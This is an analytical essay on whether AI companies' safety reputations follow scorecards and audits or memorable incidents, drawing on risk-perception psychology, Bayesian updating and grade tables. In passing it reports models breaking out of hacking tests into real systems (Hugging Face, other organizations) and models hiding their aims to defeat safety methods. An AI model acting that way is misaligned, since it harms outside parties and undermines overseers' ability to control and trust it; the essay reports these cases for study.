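# Do AI companies' safety reputations follow measured practice or a few well-known incidents?

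## What a safety reputation is and what it could rest on

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build some of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The safety reputation of such a company is what a given audience believes about how well it prevents harm from its AI systems. Those beliefs could rest on measured practice, which is whatever someone can establish systematically about the company's safety work through documents, tests, audits or records. They could also rest on salient incidents, which are single events that many people hear of and remember, regardless of what the events show about the underlying risk. Most people presumably draw on some of both. It matters which has more influence, because companies have reason to invest in whatever improves their reputation.

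In July 2026, a measure of OpenAI's safety practice and an incident at the company pointed in opposite directions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a scorecard that grades companies on the same criteria. In the July 7 edition, OpenAI led nine companies in risk assessment, which covers how thoroughly a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and lets outsiders test them. Two weeks later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models in one of its internal tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

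The scorecard and the news of the break-in gave very different pictures of OpenAI, and neither was plainly wrong. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, so its graders could not have taken the break-in into account. The break-in also happened during a test of the models' hacking ability, and the risk-assessment grade rewards companies for running such tests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #78*, reported that models had also escaped internal testing at Anthropic, which had the best overall grade.

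### Who holds these beliefs

A company has a different safety reputation with each audience, and each audience wants something different from it. Members of the public decide which chatbot to use and which politicians to support. Many of them will see only a headline about a scorecard, and it may not help them choose. AFP, for example, reported the July grades under a headline about the whole industry, *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026). The public also hears about incidents. In *AI's four colliding crises*, Pandey (2026) described the Hugging Face breach as the first in a wave of safety revelations, and counted those revelations among the causes of a wider loss of trust in AI. Pandey also reported that voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures that November, though those votes are weak evidence of what people think of a particular company's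 safety work.

Business customers use reputation more narrowly, to choose a supplier and write a contract. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommended that they use the July grades as a benchmark of how well a vendor governs itself, but cautioned that the grades do not certify how safely any one model performs in production.

Job applicants commit years of their careers based on what they believe about a company's safety. The State of AI, a site that covers the industry, retold the case of Coxon, who joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its safety reputation and later told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work there was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept moving. Researchers outside the companies have to decide whose findings to trust and whom to work with, and some also publish grades of the companies. People do not all mean the same thing by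 "safety". Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at an independent research group, argued in the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* that Anthropic has always fallen short of its safety-first reputation because it concentrates on future catastrophes and neglects the harm that today's chatbots can do. An admirer of Anthropic who defines safety differently could accept all of her facts and still disagree with her conclusion.

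Investors care about safety because failures cost money. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an interview about the company's planned share sale, Rolfes said a failure could hurt shareholders through, among other things, legal liability, slower deployments and damage to business customers' trust. Anthropic raised similar worries in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling stock to the public. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company warned its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models could harm its reputation however the litigation ends, and could lead customers to delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protections.

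A reputation for caution can even hurt a company with regulators and lawmakers, who decide which companies to question and what to require of them. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that its stance on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

### The layers of measured practice

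Types of evidence about a company's safety work differ in how closely they relate to actual harm and in how much control the company has over them.

The outermost layer consists of promises, mainly in the safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will identify, measure and limit severe risks from its models. A good framework replaces a vague tolerance for risk with a measurable threshold and specifies how the company will respond if it is crossed. Outsiders can easily read and compare frameworks, but companies can rewrite them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. It also found that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from what those companies did, and called stated commitments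 "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute is not neutral, since it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. Still, anyone can check a change in a published pledge by comparing the old and new texts.

A safety reputation could also rest on system cards (or model cards), which developers usually publish when they release a model. A system card describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards, so it covers what the company did for one model, while a framework sets out what the company will do in general. The weakness of system cards is that companies write their own. The institute concedes that it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are truthful.

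A prospectus is also a company's own account, but its risk factors are a legal representation, as The State of AI noted, and the company is liable for them to people deciding whether to buy the stock. That liability gives the company a reason not to play down dangers, but also a reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of, so the length of the list is poor evidence of how dangerous the company is. Anthropic's risk factors run to more than 90 pages, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

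Outside checks avoid some of this. An external audit is a check of a company's practice by a body that the company does not control. The term covers several jobs. An outside expert may judge whether the developer's own safety tests were sound, or may get access to the model before release and run new tests. An auditor may also check whether the company follows its own framework. A company can allow one of these and refuse the others. Evaluators also vary in how independent they are, so the institute asks companies in its survey about any financial, governance or commercial ties to the evaluators they name. After the July break-in, OpenAI said that two outside research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, would assess how its models had behaved and would publish the terms of their engagement. Readers need those terms because even a strong-minded evaluator depends on the company for access.

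The innermost layer is what happens once people or companies put the systems to real use. Evidence for it includes incident records, lawsuits and complaints. The institute says its Current Harms grading domain covers demonstrated outcomes, but much of the evidence there comes from safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. A benchmark result is closer to an outside test than to a record of harm. The institute treats benchmark performance as a floor and acknowledges that its approach probably understates the extent of harm.

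### What counts as an incident

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or could easily have caused it. The institute's definition also requires that someone reported the event publicly, and its graders consider both what happened and how the company responded.

Some incidents harm the people who use a product. Plaintiffs have sued OpenAI and Google over deaths by suicide, alleging that chatbots encouraged or affirmed the users' self-harm, though these allegations are not findings. In other incidents, the user does the harm. According to the AI Now Institute page, criminals have misused Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in fraud schemes and attempts to create malware, and cybersecurity researchers say someone used it to steal Mexican government data. In a third kind of incident, a model acts outside its permitted bounds, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face. Anthropic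 has disclosed that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one of them reached an individual's personal information. Mills reported that the company also said it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks, so "outside its permitted bounds" describes what a model accessed and does not imply a motive.

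These distinctions matter because different precautions prevent different incidents. Protecting a distressed user depends largely on how a company designs and trains its chatbot. Stopping a fraudster requires monitoring accounts, and keeping a model inside a test environment requires secure computing infrastructure. A company might do one of these well and another badly, and a single word like "safe" would hide that difference.

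Some events fit none of these types. The July scorecard mentions a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a US military strike on a school that killed many civilians. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in such a strike. He said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. If that is right, the customer was using the product as the company allowed, and the harm fell on bystanders. Whether this counts against Anthropic's safety depends on whether one blames the company for allowing that use.

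People also need to know who was responsible for an incident before it can affect anyone's reputation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the July intrusion without naming a culprit. OpenAI announced five days later that the models involved were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### Why every basis for judgment is a proxy

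Nobody can compare AI companies' reputations with how safe the companies really are, though that would be the simplest test. A company's safety depends on how likely its systems are to cause harm, and how bad the harm would be, across all the ways the coming years might go, and observers see only one of those ways.

Suppose one company runs a 1% chance of a disaster each year and another runs a 5% chance, with each year independent of the others. The first has about a 95% chance of avoiding disaster for five years, and the second about a 77% chance. Both will most likely have clean records, even though the second runs five times the risk. Smaller harms happen often enough to be counted, but how well they predict large ones is an open question. The systems also keep changing, so last year's model's record may be a poor guide to this year's model.

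Seeing everything inside the company would help, but it would not solve the problem. Nolan reported that Anthropic told investors its models are getting better at defeating some of its safety methods, partly by hiding their aims. Anthropic said its ability to measure alignment (how well a model's behavior matches its developers' intentions) "may decline as a result". Outsiders have much less information. They rarely learn how well a company protects its model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and they have no good measure of safety culture. When a company publishes little, a grader cannot easily tell whether its work is poor or good but unpublished. All four layers of measured practice are therefore proxies for safety, as are incidents.

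### Three tests of whether reputation tracks practice

One way to compare reputation with measured practice is to check whether companies rank in the same order on both. The usual tool is a rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree, from -1 if one is the exact reverse of the other to 1 if they are identical.

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6*S* ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of companies and *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each company's two ranks. As a small example, two domains from the July scorecard can stand in for reputation and practice. In risk assessment, Meta got a D+, xAI a D- and the Chinese developer Z.ai an F. In current harms, Z.ai got a C-, Meta a D- and xAI an F.

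| Company | Rank, risk assessment | Rank, current harms | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1 | 2 | -1 | 1 |
| xAI | 2 | 3 | -1 | 1 |
| Z.ai | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The squares add up to 6, and the correlation is 1 − 36 ÷ 24, or -0.5. Three companies are too few to show that companies which assess risk better do worse on harm. They can stand in only six different orders, so chance alone would produce perfect agreement one time in six. Across all nine companies, with tied companies sharing the average of their places, the same two sets of letter grades give a correlation of about 0.64. Nearly all studies of AI companies have the problem of small samples, because there are so few companies to rank.

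Ranks also omit the size of the gaps between companies. In the July overall scores, Anthropic was 0.38 points above OpenAI and Z.ai was 0.01 above Alibaba Cloud, but a rank correlation counts each gap as one place. Letter grades lose information too. They don't show OpenAI's lead in risk assessment, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind also got a C+.

Another test is whether a company's reputation changes when its practice does. Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the scorecard, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. If those moves reflected changes in practice, an audience that tracked practice should have come to think better of Meta and worse of xAI. But some of the movement may have come from two indicators the institute added between the editions. A reputation can also reasonably fall when practice hasn't changed, because people may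 only then have learned of a long-standing weakness.

The most demanding test is whether companies with better reputations go on to cause less harm. A researcher would need to record opinions before the harm occurs and adjust for exposure, meaning how much a system is used or tested, because more exposure creates more chances for something to go wrong. A company with a hundred times as many users as an equally careful rival will receive more complaints.

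A reputation can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, an audience that had always ranked Anthropic first would have agreed with the top of the July ranking, but only by luck if it would have ranked Anthropic first whatever the company did.

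## Why single incidents weigh so heavily, and how much they reveal

A single event can change what people think of a company, while months of ordinary operation go unnoticed. Psychologists studied why long before today's AI companies existed, using word counts, causes of death and small gambles. The effect is partly an error of judgment, but it is also partly sound reasoning, because a serious accident is evidence about the company that had it. The strength of that evidence depends on how often such accidents happen and on who finds and reports them.

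### Judging by what comes to mind

Hardly anyone who forms an opinion of an AI company has statistics on its failures. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people without statistics estimate how common something is from how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. It usually works because people remember common things more easily than rare ones, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example easy to recall.

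In one of their ten studies, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. In another study, closer to the case of company reputations, listeners heard 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. When asked whether the list had more men or more women, 80 of 99 listeners wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. A company with one famous incident might likewise seem more accident-prone than a company with several obscure ones because the famous incident is easier to recall, though a memory test with names is only indirect evidence of that.

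Those tasks had answers that someone could count, but nobody can count how often a particular company will cause a disaster. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge one-off events by recalling similar cases or by imagining a story that leads to the outcome. In their example, a clinician wonders whether a depressed patient will attempt suicide. The clinician may compare the patient with those who did, because they are the most memorable, and forget the many depressed patients who never did. A similar mistake would be to conclude that testing AI models' hacking ability is reckless because a memorable break-in happened during such a test, without asking how many of these tests ended uneventfully.

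In one experiment in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), 74 people estimated annual US deaths from 40 causes after being told the figure for one other cause, either motor vehicle accidents (50,000) or electrocution (1,000). They judged that accidents killed about as many people as all diseases combined, although diseases killed 15 times as many. They also thought floods killed more people than asthma, when asthma killed nine times as many.

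To find out where the errors came from, the researchers went through 184 days of the local newspaper. It reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide killed more people, and it never mentioned a death from diabetes or breast cancer. How often the newspaper reported a cause of death predicted the errors in these estimates better than any of the seven other measures tested. This correlation is what one would expect if people were relying on availability, though it can't prove that the news caused the errors.

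The participants' average estimates of annual deaths correlated at about 0.9 with the true figures on a logarithmic scale. But the true figures ranged from about one death a year to more than 1.7 million, so they could do well just by knowing that cancer kills more people than botulism. People with similar abilities could probably tell a reckless AI company from a careful one but still rank two similar companies in the wrong order.

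Warning people that publicity and memorability distort their judgments did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed new participants 19 pairs of causes of death that earlier volunteers had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked for better ones. Some participants also read an explanation of the distortion. On average, 53.8% of them improved on the earlier answer, compared with 52.4% of those who had not read it. Telling people that a headline is unrepresentative may therefore do little to correct its effect.

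### Signals and cascades

People may also treat an accident as a sign of what is coming. Paul Slovic, who had worked on the causes-of-death experiments, made this argument in the journal *Science* in 1987. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little wider disturbance, because people feel they understand trains. A small accident in an unfamiliar technology can have much larger consequences if people take it as a warning of worse to come. Slovic's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which killed nobody at the time but was enormously costly for the nuclear industry. This reaction may be reasonable, because people who know little about a technology have more to learn from each accident than people who have watched it for decades.

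Beliefs about risk also spread from person to person. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes a process called an availability cascade, in which repeating a claim about a risk makes it seem more plausible, so more people repeat it. A salient event usually starts the cascade. It continues because some people know little about the matter and adopt the view of others who seem to know more. Others want approval, so they express what they take to be the dominant view, or at least do not contradict it.

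Kuran and Sunstein point out that it can be rational for a poorly informed person to follow others. But a thousand people may then agree because of what a handful of them knew. People with good information of their own may not be swayed. If that holds for AI companies, specialists who have read a company's test results should change their minds less after an incident than the general public does. These cascades of opinion can also stay within one group, such as a circle of activists, so different audiences may reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

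Some people try to start cascades on purpose. Corporations have publicized unusually large damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits, and environmental groups have publicized disasters to build support for tighter regulation. An AI company's rivals and critics can do the same after an incident. Kuran and Sunstein do not think such campaigns are always harmful, since they can draw attention to long-neglected problems. To guard against the harmful ones, they proposed an accessible scientific database of risks, so that people would depend less on popular impressions. A good scorecard of AI companies could serve a similar purpose.

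### Why people who have seen no accident may worry too little

Research so far suggests that people overrate rare and dramatic dangers. They often underrate these dangers when they learn about them from their own experience.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) had 100 students choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the exact odds. The other half pressed two buttons to see sample outcomes, as many times as they liked, and then made one choice for real money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a gamble with a 10% chance of losing 32, and the gamble was slightly worse on average. Among the students who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled.

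The two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points across the six problems. Every difference was in the direction expected if the students who sampled gave the rare outcome too little weight, though one could easily have been due to chance. These students had stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 draws per problem, and 78% saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability implied.

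Researchers disagree about how much of the effect is due to these small samples. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that sampling error explained the gap, while Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events even after accounting for sampling error. The dispute matters less for AI companies, because their users have small samples too. Someone who uses a chatbot 1,000 times will almost certainly never experience a harm that it causes once in 100,000 uses.

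Hertwig and colleagues suggest this is one reason doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. Parents read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after a certain vaccine, while few doctors have ever seen it happen. Daily users of an AI system and people who know it mainly from the news may disagree in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the students who read about their gambles were always given the odds, while a news story describes a rare event without them.

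### How much one incident should change a belief

The experiments show that people make mistakes with rare events, but not how people should respond to an incident. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, gives an answer for a simplified case.

Suppose a company is either safe, averaging 0.1 serious incidents a year, or unsafe, averaging 0.3. An observer who knows nothing else gives each possibility a 50% chance. If incidents happen independently at a steady average rate of *r* a year, the chance of a year without any is *e*^(−*r*), where *e* is about 2.718.

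| What happens in a year | Chance if safe | Chance if unsafe | Belief in "unsafe" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or more incidents | 9.5% | 25.9% | 73% |
| No incidents | 90.5% | 74.1% | 45% |

If an observer initially thinks a company is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the updated probability that it is unsafe is the chance of the evidence if the company is unsafe, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of the same evidence if it is safe. After a bad year, that is 25.9 ÷ (25.9 + 9.5), or about 73%. After a quiet year, it is 74.1 ÷ (74.1 + 90.5), or about 45%.

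The observer's belief rises by 23 percentage points after a bad year and falls by only 5 after a quiet one. This difference is not a bias, because both kinds of company usually have quiet years, so a quiet year does little to tell them apart. It takes about five quiet years in a row to cancel out one bad year. The public may therefore be reasoning correctly when it is slow to forgive a company for an accident.

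Still, 73% leaves more than one chance in four that the company is safe. The figure also depends on how much the two kinds of company differ. If the safe company averaged 0.25 incidents a year instead of 0.1, a bad year would raise the estimated probability that the company is unsafe to only about 54%. An observer who mistook three articles about one incident for three separate bad years would wrongly reach about 95%.

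For frequent events, the number matters. If safe companies had 10 small failures a year and unsafe ones had 30, both would almost certainly have at least one. An observer would therefore learn nothing from news of a single failure, but a full count would nearly settle whether a company was safe.

Bayes' rule also shows how to combine incidents with other information. Suppose an observer had read reassuring audits and began with only a 20% belief that the company was unsafe. The same bad year would raise that belief to about 40%. Someone who ignored the audits after the incident would overreact.

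The details of an incident can be more informative than the fact that it happened. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, a study of the US chemical industry, note that an accident may reveal that managers chose to spend too little on safety. Such a discovery is also evidence about the company's other risks. An accident whose cause no competent company would have foreseen reveals much less. So it is reasonable to take a single incident seriously when such incidents are rare among careful companies and an investigation has traced this one to something the company does routinely.

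### Why a count of reports can mislead

The calculation above assumes that the observer learns of every incident, and nobody outside an AI company does. The number of incidents that outsiders can expect to hear about from a company is a product of four things:

reported incidents = exposure × hazard per use × detection rate × disclosure rate

The number of incidents that happen equals exposure, the amount a system is used, times hazard, the average number of incidents per use. Multiplying by the detection rate, the share of incidents the company notices, gives the number it knows about. Multiplying again by the disclosure rate, the share of those that become public, gives the number everyone else hears about. Of these four factors, only the hazard describes how safe each use of the system is.

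Here are two invented companies, where a run is one use of the system.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Hazard per run | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Incidents that happen | 10 | 10 |
| Detection rate | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Incidents the company notices | 9 | 3 |
| Disclosure rate | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Incidents that become public | about 8 | about 1 |

Company A is five times safer per run than Company B, but the public hears of about eight incidents at A and about one at B. A looks worse because more people use it, it searches harder for problems, and it is more open about what it finds. Total harm is the same at both companies, so someone who cares about total harm rather than risk per use should rate them equally.

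Adjusting for exposure does not fix the comparison. A has about 8.1 public incidents per million runs and B has 4.5, so B still looks safer. An analyst would also need the detection and disclosure rates. The detection rate is especially hard to learn because even the company does not know how many incidents it missed.

Differences in reporting can even reverse the meaning of an incident. If the safe company in the Bayesian example had A's detection and disclosure rates and the unsafe one had B's, the safe company would average 0.081 public incidents a year and the unsafe one 0.027. An observer who knew this and heard of an incident should lower their belief that the company is unsafe from 50% to about 26%. A year with no reports should raise it from 50% to 51%.

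A company that knows people judge it by the number of reported incidents has an incentive to detect and disclose fewer of them. If Company A worked hard and halved its hazard, its public incidents would fall from about eight to about four. If it instead cut its detection and disclosure rates to Company B's level, its public incidents would fall to about one without preventing any incidents.

Some incidents become public without the company's help, as the July break-in at Hugging Face did. Victims' reports depend less on a company's honesty, so they allow a fairer comparison between companies, provided the victims can work out whose system was involved.

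### When one company's accident harms the others

Each company has its own reputation, but companies in the same industry also share one. Barnett and King compare the shared reputation to a fishery or a forest, which any one user can damage for everyone. When outsiders can't tell companies apart, they treat one company's accident as information about all of them.

Barnett and King tested this with data on accidents in the US chemical industry. They found that one firm's accident harmed other firms more after a major crisis in the industry, and less after the industry set up a program to regulate itself. They describe similar effects in other industries. When one pharmaceutical company recalled a drug, a group of 50 rival stocks lost about 1% of its value. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more value than the company making the recall. Share prices reflect expected regulation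 and lost sales as well as reputation, and Barnett and King acknowledge that the earlier studies had not separated these causes.

After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, an executive at Amoco, another oil company, complained that the firm would "have to live with the sins of our brothers". An AI company with a good record could likewise lose trust because of an incident at another company. Pandey's account of 2026, in which revelations about particular companies contributed to a wider loss of trust in AI, fits this pattern. If an incident at one company lowers trust in all of them by the same amount, a comparison of rankings would miss the effect because their order would stay the same.

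Sharing a reputation weakens each company's reason to be careful. Suppose an accident would cost an industry $100 million in lost trust, and the company responsible would bear $30 million of it. A precaution that lowers the yearly chance of an accident by 10 percentage points is then worth $10 million a year to the industry but only $3 million to the company. If the precaution costs $5 million a year, a company that thinks only of its own reputation will not pay for it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists this kind of free riding among the main obstacles to self-regulation.

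A company that suffers from its rivals' accidents has a reason to want its rivals to be careful. The American Chemistry Council, the chemical industry's trade association, started a program called Responsible Care in 1989 because the public thought badly of the industry. *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation*, which uses ten years of data from the chemical industry, reports evidence that firms took part to keep a generally beneficial program going, even though a better public image would benefit them whether or not they took part.

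Barnett and King report that, for several important programs of this kind, researchers have found no evidence that members reduced their harmful practices, even though the programs benefited firms in the industry. An industry can apparently protect its shared reputation without becoming measurably safer.

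## Published scorecards and the experts who grade companies

Scorecards let outsiders compare AI companies without waiting for an accident. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), experts graded companies on almost everything they have made public about safety. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, scores only the text of their safety frameworks. Researchers at Stanford score how much companies disclose about their models. The Safety Index and SaferAI rank the largest companies in much the same order. But these scorecards mostly measure what companies write down and disclose, so even a notorious incident may hardly change a company's grade.

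### How the AI Safety Index arrives at a grade

The index comes out about twice a year, and the July 2026 edition is the fourth. The institute chose companies mainly by their models' performance on Arena, a public leaderboard, but also wanted at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. That is presumably why it added Mistral, a French company that came last.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators sorted into six domains. Each indicator covers one aspect of a company's practice, such as whether it rewards outsiders who find flaws in its models or how much of its whistleblowing policy it has published. Most of the evidence came from company documents, benchmark results and news reports. The institute also emailed each company a 35-question survey to fill the gaps.

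Six academics and the head of a youth advocacy group then graded the companies. A reviewer gives a company one letter grade for a whole domain and decides how much each indicator in that domain should count. Not every reviewer grades every domain. The institute converts the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B and so on, with a plus or minus worth about 0.3) and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

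| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
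| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Companies received their lowest grades in existential safety, which covers preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy for these risks. Those companies scored above the rest because they had done more research on the problem and given more support to outside researchers.

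The overall scores look more precise than they are. OpenAI's 2.28 fell just short of the 2.3 it needed for a C+, which it had earned in December with a 2.31. (The institute's own chapter on results still calls the 2.28 a C+.) If four reviewers graded a domain and one of them had marked OpenAI a full letter higher, its overall score would have risen by 1 ÷ 4 ÷ 6, or about 0.04, enough to keep its C+. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed. A gap of 0.01, like the one between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, is almost meaningless, but the 0.69 gap between Google DeepMind and Meta would remain under almost any plausible change of reviewers.

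The Future of Life Institute's advocacy on AI risk could also affect the grades. In its summary of the index, the institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure" on companies. Low grades for the whole industry help its case for regulation. The indicators also reflect some of its views. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable.

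It is less clear why the institute would favor one company over another. If its concern with catastrophe distorted the ranking, the effect should be greatest in the existential safety domain, but removing that domain would leave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI in the same order. The institute's outlook probably affects how low the grades are more than how the companies rank.

Those five companies rank in the same order in every domain, except for ties and OpenAI's narrow lead in risk assessment, which the letter grades don't show. Perhaps companies that are careful about one aspect of safety tend to be careful about the others. Or there may be a halo effect, where a reviewer who thinks well of a company overall grades it generously on everything. If so, the grades in all six domains would partly measure the reputation that companies already have among experts. Only the confidential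 grades could settle which explanation is right. And since the institute picked the seven reviewers itself, their grades are weak evidence of which companies AI researchers in general trust.

### Scoring the text of safety frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) took a narrower approach for SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one, and gave no credit for anything in system cards or research papers. An earlier SaferAI assessment had counted those documents, but large companies publish far more of them than small ones, and a research paper may describe something a company tried once and then dropped.

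The study used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept, which could be a number of deaths for biological risks. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it never mentions, 25% for a sketchy treatment, and 100% only for an exemplary one. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

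Two researchers did the initial scoring, and two more checked every score for consistency. The study gives the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees with one can look up the passage and judge it differently. Readers can't do this with the index, because its reviewers weigh the evidence privately.

Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21%, Google DeepMind with 20% and xAI with 16%. Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%, and a framework that combined the best passage any company had written on each criterion would have scored 54%. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational because AI risk management is so young. A score of 34% does not mean that Anthropic controls about a third of its risks.

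Stelling and colleagues acknowledge two important limits of the scores. Companies may do more or less than their frameworks say, and the criteria check whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could get credit for having a danger threshold even if it set the threshold so high that no model would trigger it in time.

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, is an awkward case because SaferAI helped write its framework and then ranked the company third. It would not be surprising for a framework to score highly on criteria that its advisers know so well. The study discloses SaferAI's role in footnotes, and readers can check G42's scores against the published reasoning. Leaving G42 out would not change the order of the other 11 companies.

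G42's rank also suggests how much a company can gain from good drafting. It ranked above Meta and Google DeepMind, which build more capable models and have done far more safety research. A framework written with the criteria in mind may be a real improvement, since it commits the company to more. But the score rises when the company publishes the text, whether or not anyone there changes how they work.

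### Scores for transparency

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their foundation models, the large AI models that developers can adapt to many uses. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each got 14 out of 100, among the lowest scores in the index's history. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, neither company shares any information about its training data, its models' risks or the steps it takes to reduce them.

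The title of that summary needs some caution, because the researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025, so a company could disclose as much as before and still get a lower score. There is also a possible conflict of interest. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) discloses that Klyman took a job in October 2025 at Google, one of the companies scored. It says that the team had finalized all the scores by then, and that a colleague independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

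Graders can disagree about how transparent a company is. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own transparency reports, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic did not submit one, so the researchers prepared its report. Yet Anthropic has the best information-sharing grade in the AI Safety Index, where it gets credit for publishing its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and a description of how it wants the models to behave.

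AI Lab Watch, an older scorecard by Zach Stein-Perlman, was last updated in September 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Like the AI Safety Index, it covered many aspects of safety, and it scored Google DeepMind at 20% and Meta at 5%. The Future of Life Institute still uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' safety research as evidence and adds newer work to it.

### How closely the rankings agree

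Five companies appear in both the AI Safety Index and SaferAI's study, which is just enough for a rough rank correlation.

| Company | SaferAI score | SaferAI rank | Index rank, July 2026 | Difference | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | 21% | 3 | 4 | -1 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| xAI | 16% | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

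The squared rank differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − (6 × 2) ÷ (5 × 24), or 0.9. Five companies can be ranked in 120 ways. One of these matches SaferAI's order exactly, and four others differ only by swapping two neighbors. A random ranking would therefore have a correlation of at least 0.9 in 5 out of 120 cases, or about 4% of the time.

With the December 2025 ranking, the correlation is lower, at 0.7, because xAI was then ahead of Meta and the squared rank differences add up to 6. Of the 120 possible orderings, 14 (about 12%) would give a correlation at least that high. The rise to 0.9 in July doesn't show that the graders came to agree more, because xAI's lead over Meta in December was only 0.07 points. If Meta had been slightly ahead, the correlation would have been 0.9 then too.

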